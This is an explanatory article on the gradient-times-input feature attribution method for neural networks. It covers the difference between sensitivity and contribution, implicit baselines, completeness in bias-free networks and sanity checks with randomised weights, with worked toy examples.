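# Gradient times input and its sensitivity to input shifts

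## Sensitivity and contribution

Gradient times input is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It scores each input feature, such as a pixel in a photograph or a reading in a weather model, by multiplying the feature's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that feature. A positive score means that, according to the method, the feature raised the output, and a negative score means that it lowered the output. Methods that score input features like this are called feature attribution methods, and gradient times input is among the simplest. It needs one forward pass through the network, one backward pass and a multiplication. Researchers have applied it to image classifiers, models of DNA sequences, and weather and climate models. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value changes what the scores measure.

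### A network, its gradient and a map

For present purposes a neural network is a function. Numbers go in and a score comes out. An image classifier takes in the brightness values of the pixels, three per pixel for a colour photograph, and returns one score for each class it knows, such as "car" or "boat". In between lie layers of simple units, the neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant that depends on no input (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. In most of the networks that matter here this function is the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative number into zero. In symbols, the output $a_k$ of a neuron is

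$$a_k = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j w_{jk}\,a_j + b_k\Big),$$

where the $a_j$ are the numbers coming in, the $w_{jk}$ are the weights and $b_k$ is the bias. Training sets the weights and biases. After training they stay fixed, and an explanation concerns only how the finished function treats one particular input.

The gradient of the output with respect to the input is a list of partial derivatives, one per feature. Each gives the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone changes a little. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and bias −1 returns 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 for the inputs 3 and 1. Raising the first input to 3.1 raises the output to 4.2. The derivatives at this point are the weights, 2 and −1. For the inputs 1 and 4, the total is −3 and the neuron returns 0. A small change to either input leaves the output at 0, so both derivatives are zero. A deep network chains many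 such units, and applying the chain rule backwards from the output yields all the derivatives in one pass. Training uses the same procedure, called backpropagation, to work out how to adjust the weights, but here it continues back to the input features, such as pixels.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) turned this gradient into a picture. They took a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes and computed the derivative of the winning class's score with respect to every pixel. They then kept the largest absolute value among each pixel's three colour channels and laid out the results in the shape of the photograph. The result is a gradient map. They used the raw class score instead of the probability that the network's last step (the softmax) computes from it, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other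 classes fall. The maps carried information about where objects were, and the team used them to guide the drawing of boxes around objects, with no boxes in the training data. This gave an error of 46.4% in a localisation contest, compared with 29.9% for the winner, who trained on boxes.

Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use the term "attribution map" for the scores of all input features, arranged in the shape of the input, whatever method produced them. Positive scores are usually shown in red and negative ones in blue. A gradient map that keeps only absolute values doesn't distinguish positive from negative scores.

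### What would change the output, and what made it up

A gradient measures sensitivity, which is how the output would change if the input changed. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed using gradients to explain single predictions, some years before this became common for image networks. The sign of each derivative shows whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the predicted probability, and its size shows by how much. One example in the paper was a classifier that separated the flower *Iris versicolor* from two other iris species. The petals of *versicolor* lie between those of the other two species in area, so the gradients pointed towards larger petals for flowers of one species and towards smaller petals for the other. They showed how a flower would have to differ for the classifier to change its prediction.

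A feature's contribution is the part of the output credited to that feature, which is different from the output's sensitivity to it. The tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) illustrates the difference with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity addresses the question "what makes this image more/less a car?", while a decomposition of the score addresses "what makes this image a car?"

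Ancona and colleagues give an example with money in which the two answers come apart completely. Suppose that a person's capital in ten years depends on two investments, $x_1$ and $x_2$, as

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2 .$$

The gradient consists of the two coefficients, 1.05 and 10, which are all anyone needs to decide where to invest the next dollar. It should go into $x_2$, where it returns almost ten times as much as in $x_1$, however much the person has already invested. Now suppose the person has put 100,000 dollars into $x_1$ and 1,000 into $x_2$. The capital is 115,000 dollars, of which $x_1$ contributed 1.05 × 100,000 = 105,000 and $x_2$ contributed 10 × 1,000 = 10,000. (The paper misprints the last figure as 1,000, which is inconsistent with its own total of 115,000.) So $x_1$ contributed more than ten times as much as $x_2$, even though the capital is nearly ten times as sensitive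 to $x_2$.

| | Gradient | Amount invested | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.05 | 100,000 | 105,000 |
| $x_2$ | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

An adviser who recommends $x_2$ and an accountant who traces most of the fortune to $x_1$ are both reading the model correctly. The mistake is to confuse their rankings, which the field's terminology makes easy. Many authors also class gradient maps as feature attribution, although according to *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (2025) they are not attributions in the classical sense. Ancona and colleagues call the two kinds "local" and "global" attribution, which is a little unfortunate because both concern one input at a time.

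Simonyan and colleagues also reasoned from a linear model, in which a class score is the weights times the pixels, plus a bias. They observed that the size of a weight defines the importance of its pixel. Under that rule, $x_2$ would be the most important input in the investment example. The rule is less odd for pixels than for money, because pixel values all share one unit and one range. But a large weight on a dark pixel may still have added very little to the score.

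Units show whether a number is a sensitivity or a contribution. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for geoscience, notes that a sensitivity has units of output per unit of input, while a contribution has the units of the output. If a model predicts rainfall from temperature and pressure, its two gradients are in millimetres per degree and millimetres per hectopascal, so ranking them means little until someone decides how many hectopascals to treat as equivalent to one degree. The two contributions are both in millimetres and can be compared directly.

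Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, measured how much the two answers differ in a network trained to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos. The system's state consists of three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and traces a butterfly shape with two lobes. Near the centre of the butterfly, a tiny nudge decides which lobe the path enters next, and the gradients are largest there. Gradient times input gives $x$ and $y$ low scores in the same region because both are close to zero. Over 500 sampled states, gradient scores were almost uncorrelated with the scores of gradient times input and closely related methods. The correlation was between −0.08 and 0.02 for signed scores and at most 0.35 for their absolute values. We can't infer from a system with three inputs what the correlation would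 be for a photograph with 150,000. But the result does show that the reversal in the investment example isn't limited to hand-picked numbers, although some of the gap arises because the most unstable region of this system happens to lie near $x = y = 0$.

### The product

The accountant's calculation multiplied each coefficient by the amount invested. Gradient times input does the same for any differentiable model. For a model $f$ and an input $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the score of feature $i$ is

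$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

A feature gets a score far from zero only if it is present in the input, meaning its value is nonzero, and the model's output is sensitive to it.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) introduced gradient times input in *Not Just A Black Box* as a comparison for their own method, DeepLIFT. They observed that gradient maps could be "substantially improved by simply multiplying the gradient with the input signal", and their evidence was visual, a row of maps from a network trained on small photographs. In the same sentence, they also noted that the product approximates how the output would change if the input were set to zero, an argument that has lasted longer. Ancona and colleagues later built on this kind of reasoning. They found it unclear how much of the maps' sharper look came from the sharpness of the original photograph,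 and argued that the real reason to multiply by the input is that it turns a sensitivity into a contribution. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) has since extended the method to hidden units. It isolates the part of the gradient that flows through chosen groups of these units and multiplies it by the input to map which pixels drove the output through them.

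For a linear model without a bias the approximation is exact, and it is easy to see why. Such a model is a plain sum,

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n ,$$

and its derivative with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$ at every input. The score $x_i w_i$ is therefore literally the $i$-th term of the sum. Set feature $i$ to zero and the output drops by exactly this amount, whatever values the other features have. Add up all the scores and the output comes back with nothing left over. People who work with linear models did this long before anyone gave it a name. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note that practitioners regularly inspect the products of coefficients and feature values to debug predictions, and that the gradient is the natural counterpart of the coefficients in a deep network, which makes the product a reasonable place to start.

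Adding a bias $b$ to the linear model gives $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. This does not change the derivatives or the scores, so the scores sum to $f(x) - b$ and no feature receives credit for the bias. In a nonlinear network, the derivatives vary with the input, and the gap between the output and the sum of the scores can vary too.

### Compared with what?

The bias that drops out of the sum is a clue to something the formula leaves unstated. In the linear model $b$ is the output for an input of all zeros, $f(0)$, and the scores account for the distance between that output and the actual one. For a general model the first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the function by its tangent at $x$, gives the approximate version:

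$$f(x) - f(0) \approx \sum_i x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

A contribution is always measured from such a starting point. Sundararajan and colleagues trace this need to the way people ordinarily assign blame, by comparing an outcome with what would have happened without the cause. The input that represents the cause's absence is called the baseline. Gradient times input uses a baseline of zero for every feature. Its score could be written as $(x_i - 0)\cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$, but the zero is usually left out, so users may not notice that a baseline has been chosen. Higgs and colleagues therefore class the method as "implicit-baseline", as opposed to methods that require the user to specify a baseline.

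The choice of baseline matters even for the investments. The contributions of 105,000 and 10,000 are relative to investing nothing. Suppose instead that the 100,000 dollars in $x_1$ came as an inheritance locked in a trust, so that the only real decision concerned $x_2$. The sensible baseline is then 100,000 in $x_1$ and zero in $x_2$, and the contributions become 0 and 10,000, even though the model, the investments and the gradient are unchanged.

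The geoscience study with the argument about units also gives the example of $\sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$ with both inputs at zero. The output is 0 + 1 = 1. The derivatives are 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$, so the output is sensitive only to $X_1$, but the study credits the whole output to $X_2$ because the cosine term supplies the 1. Gradient times input scores both features zero because both inputs are zero. This is consistent with the method's baseline of zero, since the input equals the baseline and there is no difference to explain. The study instead measures the cosine term against the absence of that term, which is different from setting $X_2 = 0$.

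Whether zero is a good stand-in for absence depends on how the data are encoded. In the DNA models of Shrikumar and colleagues, four numbers represent each position in a sequence, one for each of the letters A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for the others. Zero therefore does mean that a letter is absent, and the product picks out the gradient for the letter that is present. In a photograph whose pixel values run upwards from 0, zero means black, and a black pixel scores zero no matter how strongly the network responds to it. Simonyan and colleagues, like many others, subtracted the average training image from their photographs, so for their network an input of zeros is that average image. The Lorenz system, in its original coordinates, never visits the state with all three numbers at zero in its long-run motion.

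Rescaling a feature does not change its gradient times input score if the model is adjusted to match. If a distance is recorded in kilometres instead of metres, its value shrinks a thousandfold and its gradient grows a thousandfold, so their product stays the same. Adding a constant to every input does change the scores, even if the model is adjusted to keep every output the same, because it moves the zero point from which the inputs are measured.

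## When the scores add up to the output

Completeness is the property that the scores of all features sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Gradient times input has a baseline of zero, so its scores should sum to $f(x) - f(0)$. In a linear model they do. In most deep networks they don't, and a network with two hidden neurons is large enough to show where the difference comes from:

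$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad f = 2h_1 + 3h_2 .$$

The network's only bias is the −1 in $h_1$. For the input $x = (3, 1)$, the neurons return $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 2$, so the output is 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. Both neurons are active, so a small increase in $x_1$ raises both by the same amount and raises the output by 2 + 3 = 5 times that amount. A small increase in $x_2$ raises $h_1$ but lowers $h_2$, so the output changes by 2 − 3 = −1 times the increase. The gradient is therefore (5, −1), and the scores are 3 × 5 = 15 and 1 × (−1) = −1, which sum to 14. For an input of zeros, both neurons and the network return 0, so a complete set of scores would sum to 12.

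### Following the tangent down to zero

On the Taylor reading, the 14 estimates how far the output would fall if both features went to zero. The estimate goes wrong because a ReLU network is linear only in pieces. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the output is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and near (3, 1) the toy network computes

$$f(x) = 5x_1 - x_2 - 2 .$$

Gradient times input is calculated as if this formula held all the way to zero, where it would give −2, which is 14 below the actual output of 12. But if we shrink the input towards zero, keeping $x_1$ three times as large as $x_2$, $h_1$ switches off three quarters of the way down, when the output has fallen from 12 to 1.5. Only $h_2$ is active after that, so the output falls at less than half the earlier rate and ends at 0 instead of −2.

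The estimate is exact if the function changes at a constant rate between the input and zero. A linear model always meets this condition, with or without a bias. A ReLU network meets it if no neuron switches on or off between those two points. That seems very unlikely for an image classifier, where thousands of neurons could switch between a photograph and a blank image.

At the same input, the score can be accurate for one feature and inaccurate for another. If $x_2$ alone goes to zero, the toy network's output rises from 12 to 13, which matches its score of −1. If $x_1$ alone goes to zero, both neurons switch off and the output falls by 12, although the score is 15. The effects of removing the features one at a time, 12 and −1, don't sum to 12 either. Both neurons depend on both features, so the effect of removing one depends on whether the other is still there.

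In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) consider methods that are complete relative to a baseline, give zero to features the model ignores, and score a sum of models by adding up their scores. They prove that, for smooth models, every such method returns the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes to the model cause only small changes to the scores, the remainder is at most a constant times the number of features times the model's greatest curvature. The remainder is therefore zero for linear models, which have no curvature. The proof extends to ReLU networks by rounding off the corners where neurons switch, but the curvature at a rounded corner grows as the rounding gets finer, so the bound guarantees little for these networks.

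### Why the sum is exact without biases

Without its bias, the toy network doubles its output when its input doubles, because every weighted sum doubles and the ReLU passes on the doubled value. The same holds for any positive factor and any number of layers. A function is homogeneous of degree $k$ if multiplying its input by any positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c^k$. A ReLU network without biases is therefore homogeneous of degree 1.

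Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions then settles what the scores sum to. Start from the definition, $f(cx) = c^k f(x)$, and differentiate both sides with respect to $c$. The chain rule gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(cx) = k\,c^{k-1} f(x),$$

and setting $c = 1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = k\,f(x).$$

The left-hand side is the sum of the gradient times input scores, which equals the output when the degree is 1. Such a network outputs 0 at zero input, so the scores are complete.

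When a function is homogeneous of degree $k$, the scores add up to $k$ times the output. For example, $x_1 x_2$ has degree 2, and for the inputs 3 and 4 it returns 12. Each feature gets a score of 12, so the scores sum to 24, twice the output. Dividing every score by $k$ makes them add up to the output.

*Sobolev Independence Criterion* (2019) applies the theorem to bias-free ReLU networks in order to train networks that use few of their inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove the result directly for attribution. Scaling the input up by a tiny fraction changes the output by the same fraction of itself, and the first-order Taylor expansion gives that change as the same fraction of the summed scores, so the sum equals the output. The property also holds for leaky ReLUs, max pooling (which keeps the largest value in a patch),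 average pooling and convolutions. It doesn't hold for a softmax, so the scores add up to the output when they are computed for the raw class score, but not when they are computed for the probability.

In the toy network, deleting the constant −1 makes $h_1 = 4$ and raises the output at (3, 1) from 12 to 14. The gradient is still (5, −1) and the scores are still 15 and −1, which now sum to the output.

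### The bias term

Srinivas and Fleuret extended the result to networks with biases by treating every bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so Euler's theorem applies to it, and the sum now includes the extra inputs:

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) + \sum_j b_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}(x).$$

The first sum is gradient times input. In the second, each bias's credit is its value times the derivative of the output with respect to it. The toy network has one bias, −1, and the derivative is 2, so its credit is −2. Adding this to the gradient-times-input total of 14 gives the output, 12. Srinivas and Fleuret call the input gradient and the bias credits together the full gradient.

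The bias term depends on the input, because an inactive neuron's bias has no effect on the output. At the input (0.5, 0), the toy network's $h_1$ is inactive, so the bias term is zero and the scores, 1.5 and 0, add up to the output of 1.5. In a linear model the bias term equals the output for an input of zeros, but this is not true in general. The toy network's output for zeros is 0, while its bias term at (3, 1) is −2, so subtracting the output for zeros from the output at (3, 1) would not give the sum of the scores.

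A network can also have implicit biases. Batch normalisation, a common type of layer that subtracts an average of past activations and rescales the result, acts as a bias. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that implicit biases are often much larger than explicit ones in practical networks. When a network uses a curved activation function instead of the ReLU, they take the function's tangent at the current activation and count its intercept as a bias too.

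The sum of the scores can be far from the output. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, examined a photograph of a gazelle in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with batch normalisation. The network classified the photograph correctly, giving "gazelle" a score of 18.3. She multiplied each value by its gradient at the input and at successive hidden layers, then summed the products at each layer. The totals differed greatly from 18.3, and at many layers they were negative.

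The bias term varies with the image and carries information about it, because the image determines which neurons are active, and so which biases count. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that a classifier that keeps only the bias term gets more than 30% of the test images right on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, where guessing would get 1%.

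Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that no method that gives one number per feature can guarantee both of two properties. The first is that the map stays the same as long as the input stays on one linear piece, as a gradient map does. The second is that a reader who has the map and the input can work out the output. A linear model with $D$ features has $D$ weights and a bias, which makes $D + 1$ numbers, one more than the map has. The toy network is a small example, because removing its bias changes the output but not the gradient map.

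They turned the full gradient into a picture by using the fact that biases in a convolutional layer have positions in the image. Their FullGrad map takes the absolute values of gradient times input and of each layer's bias credits, rescales them, enlarges them to the size of the photograph and adds them up. The values then no longer sum to the output. The map also leaves out the biases of fully connected layers, which have no position. In a test on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, blacking out the lowest-ranked pixels changed the network's output less for FullGrad than for four other methods. Gradient times input was not among the four, so the test doesn't show how much the biases helped. Grabska-Barwińska built a variant that replaces the bias credits with gradient times activation at hidden layers, and found its maps better than FullGrad's.

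### Completeness needs a baseline

The full gradient sums to $f(x)$ itself, with no baseline to subtract, because it credits biases as well as features. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove briefly that if a method scores only features, and gives zero to any feature that never affects the output, its scores can't always sum to $f(x)$.

No scores can satisfy both requirements for a model that ignores its input and always returns the same nonzero number $c$. No feature affects the output, so the first requirement makes every score zero, and the sum is 0. The second requirement makes the sum $c$. With a baseline, the scores must instead sum to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline, which is $c - c = 0$, so the two requirements no longer conflict.

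Gradient times input assigns zero to every feature of the constant model. This satisfies the rule about irrelevant features, but the scores don't sum to the output. The full gradient attributes all of $c$ to the model's bias. A bias-free ReLU network avoids the problem because it must return 0 for an input of zeros, so it can't be a nonzero constant. For such networks, the sums with and without the baseline are equal.

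Taimeskhanov and Garreau take the proof as one sign that the usual axioms for attribution are too rigid, and they build a framework that drops most of them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, accept the baseline as part of attribution. The proof supports at least the claim that a set of feature scores can "explain the output" only in comparison with something else.

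### Removing the biases

When biases keep the scores from adding up to the output, one remedy is to train networks without them. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) did this with three image classifiers in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* and measured how often the correct class was among each network's top five predictions on ImageNet.

| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without biases |
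|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 (a variant) | 92.56% | 91.12% |

They call the loss marginal and suggest that the networks learn some kind of averaging that stands in for the missing biases. "Marginal" seems fair for the first two networks, but ResNet-50's error rate rises from 7.44% to 8.88%, which is nearly a fifth more mistakes. Their later study, *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024), lists a ResNet-50 without batch normalisation at 75.81% accuracy and one that also lacks biases at 73.51%.

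Grabska-Barwińska set the biases to zero in more than 20 trained ImageNet classifiers. This destroyed the accuracy of most of the modern ones, all of which use batch normalisation. The few without batch normalisation lost little accuracy, and only one lost more than 1%. When she instead shrank the biases gradually and trained each network further to match its original outputs, VGG-16 recovered completely and ResNet-50 recovered more than 99% of its performance.

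For such a network, gradient times input gives a complete set of scores with one backward pass. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, is complete for ordinary networks too, but it typically needs between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations per input. In the 2021 experiments, the average relative difference between its scores and gradient times input was between 79% and 98% for the networks with biases, and at most 1.2% for those without. The extra computation matters most when the scores are used in training, for instance to discourage a model from relying on certain features. The team estimated that doing this for ResNet-50 with a sampling-based relative of integrated gradients, at 32 samples per image, takes about 130 times as long as with gradient times input.

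A second benefit comes directly from homogeneity. In a bias-free network, multiplying all the pixel values by 0.3 multiplies every class score by 0.3. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the low-contrast photograph gets the same label. Hesse and colleagues tested this with AlexNet and found that the ordinary version lost much of its accuracy as the contrast fell, while the bias-free version lost none.

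Removing biases has drawbacks beyond the loss of a point or two of accuracy. A neuron with a bias of −1 stays off until its weighted sum passes 1, but without biases every neuron has to switch at zero. The network must also return 0 for every class when the input is all zeros, which Hesse and colleagues acknowledge might cause problems. The scores are complete only relative to a baseline of zero, whether or not zero is a sensible way to represent a missing input. Hesse and colleagues recommend checking whether a model can do without its biases before using the method.

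It is also unclear how much an exact sum helps a person looking at a map. When Grabska-Barwińska removed the biases from a ResNet-50, every layer's scores for the gazelle summed to the network's output of 20.2, and the signed maps became more accurate. The unsigned maps, which show only how strongly each region matters, didn't improve much. She concluded that completeness "is not essential for interpretability", though she compared only two networks in detail.

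### Zero gradient, zero score

Gradient times input gives a feature a score of zero whenever its gradient is zero, whatever the feature's value. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the output is 1, and it would be 0 if $x$ were 0. But the slope at $x = 2$ is zero, so $x$, the only feature, gets a score of zero. Researchers call this saturation. The full gradient makes the scores add up to the output by assigning the 1 to a bias, but it still doesn't show whether $x$ mattered.

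Bias-free networks can also give a zero score to a feature that affects the output. For positive inputs, $f = \max(0, x_1) - \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2)$ returns the smaller of the two. At (5, 1) the output is 1, the gradient is (0, 1) and the scores are 0 and 1. The scores sum to the output, but $x_1$ scores 0 even though setting either feature to zero would reduce the output to zero. Completeness rules this out only when a single feature differs from the baseline, because that feature must then receive the whole difference in output.

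The DNA model in Shrikumar and colleagues' paper has a similar structure. They generated artificial sequences of 200 letters. Positive sequences contained both of two patterns, GATA and CAGATG, while negative sequences contained only one of the two, once or twice. They trained a convolutional network to tell the classes apart, then scored each letter in sequences that it classified correctly. DeepLIFT, which compares activations with their values at a baseline instead of relying on the gradient at the input, gave large scores to both patterns, while gradient times input missed GATA.

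The team built the data, so we know the right answer to the task, but we are less certain what the network used. A network that ignored GATA could not have told positive sequences from the negative ones that contained CAGATG. This one ranked a random positive sequence above a random negative one about 91% of the time, so it very probably used both motifs. The explanation in terms of zero gradients may also not hold exactly, because the hidden neurons let a fraction of a negative total through, so their gradients need not have been exactly zero. The published evidence is a plot of scores along a sequence, with no count of how many sequences gradient times input got wrong.

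## Why the maps look sharper

Shrikumar and colleagues claimed that multiplying by the input improves gradient maps. Their pictures came from a VGG16 classifier they had trained on Tiny ImageNet, which contains photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, in 200 classes. But their gradient maps showed the absolute value of every derivative, while their product maps showed only positive scores. Some pixels therefore disappeared from the product maps because of their sign, and the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of the multiplication.

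### Noise in the gradient

Gradient maps of deep networks tend to be noisy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) show one for a photograph of a gazelle, in which the bright pixels only roughly match the parts that a person would pick out. One possible cause they consider is that the scattered pixels really are central to the network's decision, so the map is accurate but hard to read. Another is that the gradient is a poor measure of importance, for instance because of saturation. They suggest a third, that the derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny changes in the input. This is plausible for a ReLU network, whose gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off.

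To look for such fluctuations, they moved a photograph in small steps towards a slightly noisier copy of itself. People couldn't tell the copy from the original, and the network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values changed a lot. This was one pixel in one photograph, so it illustrates the idea more than it tests it. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image. Using more than 50 copies makes little visible difference. The averaged maps look cleaner than ordinary gradient maps even without multiplication by the image. According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), it is still uncertain whether the noise in gradient maps reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method.

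Multiplying by the image doesn't settle that question or remove the fluctuations. It hides them wherever the image is close to zero.

### An outline without a network

The effect appears in a row of six pixels with a white object, two pixels wide, on a black background. The table shows this row multiplied by two sets of gradients, whose values are arbitrary and don't come from a network.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
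|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradients, set A | 0.4 | −0.7 | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Scores, set A | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradients, set B | −0.3 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Scores, set B | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Neither set of gradients shows an object. Both sets of scores are zero everywhere except at the object, so they show a clean outline, and that outline comes entirely from the image.

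Shades of grey have a milder version of the same effect. If the gradients are about equally large across a picture, a pixel with the value 0.9 gets scores on average nine times as large as a pixel with the value 0.1, so the map reproduces the picture's light and dark areas. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a border between black and white can also put an edge into the product even if the gradient map has none. For example, with a gradient of 0.5 at every pixel, the row above gives the scores (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0).

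They therefore found it unclear how much of the sharpness came from the original image, and Ancona and colleagues shared this doubt. Ancona and colleagues also distrust visual judgment, because people prefer maps that match their expectations, even when another map reflects the network's behaviour more closely. Someone looking at a map for the class "bird" expects to see a bird, and multiplying by a photograph of a bird helps to meet that expectation whatever the network does. Removal tests avoid this problem because they measure faithfulness, by deleting high-scoring pixels and recording how much the output changes.

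Multiplying by the input cleans up the map less for photographs than for a white object on black, because few pixels in a photograph are exactly zero. Ancona and colleagues applied gradient times input and three related methods to Inception v3, a large image classifier. All four methods predicted the sign of a pixel's effect poorly, and their maps still contained fine-grained noise.

Researchers often process the maps further before printing them. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* kept only the positive scores, averaged them over the colour channels, smoothed out isolated specks, raised the contrast sevenfold and multiplied the photograph by the result. The photograph therefore enters the final picture twice, once through the scores and once through this last multiplication. This is a reasonable way to show where the positive scores lie,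 but most of the fine detail comes from the photograph.

### Randomising the weights

If most of what people see in the maps comes from the image, the maps should look much the same for a network that has lost what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by computing a map for a trained network, replacing the trained weights with random numbers, and computing the map again for the same image. If a method reveals what the network has learned, the two maps should differ substantially.

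In the main version of the test, they worked from the output towards the input, randomising one more layer or block of layers at each step. In another version, they randomised a single layer and left the rest unchanged. They used Inception v3 for ImageNet photographs and randomised it in 17 steps, including its biases and batch-normalisation values. They also used smaller networks trained on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (images of clothing).

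The team measured the similarity of the maps in four ways. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order of the scores in two maps, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. One used the signed scores and the other used their absolute values. The other two measures, which the team used only for ImageNet photographs, compare local visual structure and the directions of edges. To check the scale, the team compared the gradient times input maps of 50 photographs with random noise. The average similarity was within 0.003 of zero on all four measures, so a high value means that two maps have something in common.

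After the team randomised several blocks of Inception v3, the gradient times input map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's shape. The map also resembled the original by the correlation of absolute values and both visual measures, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the team randomised the top layers. The team judged that plain gradients passed the test because their maps changed enough. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its map barely changed however many layers they randomised. The team gave no simple verdict on gradient times input, because its maps looked similar while the signed order of the scores changed completely.

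Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images, with more than 95% accuracy, but did no better than chance on new ones. Their gradient times input maps differed from those of properly trained networks, especially in sign, but the digits were still clearly visible. The researchers warned that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

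*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports one experiment that used no network. The experiment multiplied ImageNet photographs by two independent sets of random numbers and compared the two products, like the six-pixel example at full scale. The photograph dominated the product. Gradient times input could therefore mostly return the input whenever the gradient looks like noise.

Later experiments support this explanation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, without the final multiplication, maps from integrated gradients and several related methods did change when the weights were randomised. For networks trained on shuffled labels, versions with the multiplication still showed the digit, while versions without it looked random. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) gives a similar example for gradient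 times input itself, in which the digit 3 stayed visible in the map of a network fitted on randomised data, and a modified version of the method removed it. The modified method does better on this test, but a map can lose the shape of the input and still be wrong about a trained network.

Besides the multiplication, the image affects a map through the gradient. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a tiny network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The derivative for a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the neurons around the pixel are active. In an evenly coloured area, the neurons are either all active or all inactive, so the derivative is the same everywhere. At an edge, the pattern of active neurons can change, and the derivative changes with it. A filter with random weights can therefore mark edges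 in a plain gradient map, even without multiplication by the image.

### Signs and black pixels

The dispute over this test began with an earlier workshop paper by four of the same researchers, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in a note that covered only MNIST and integrated gradients, the method they had introduced with Yan the year before. But integrated gradients with a black baseline also multiplies by the pixel's value, so most of their argument also applies to gradient times input.

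One objection concerned black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image. Each of them scores zero whatever the weights are, so the maps of any two networks match over most of the image. Sundararajan and Taly illustrated the effect with lists of 784 random positive numbers, one for each pixel. Setting the same half of the positions to zero in two such lists is enough to raise their rank correlation above 0.8. In the six-pixel row, the absolute scores from sets A and B have a rank correlation of 0.92 because of the four shared zeros, even though the two white pixels rank in opposite order.

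The other objection was that the workshop paper compared absolute values, which treats a pixel that raised the output like one that lowered it. With the signs restored, the average correlation between the trained and the randomised network over 50 digits fell to 0.0. The six-pixel row is an extreme case, where the signed scores have a correlation of −1 because both white pixels change sign between sets A and B.

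Sundararajan and Taly also tried keeping the absolute values but leaving out the black pixels. The correlation then dropped sharply as soon as they randomised the output layer, and it levelled off at about 0.4. To find out why it didn't reach zero, they multiplied digits by random numbers, much as Adebayo and colleagues did with photographs. Pairs of these products had an average correlation of 0.424, so the remaining similarity was about what the shared image alone would produce.

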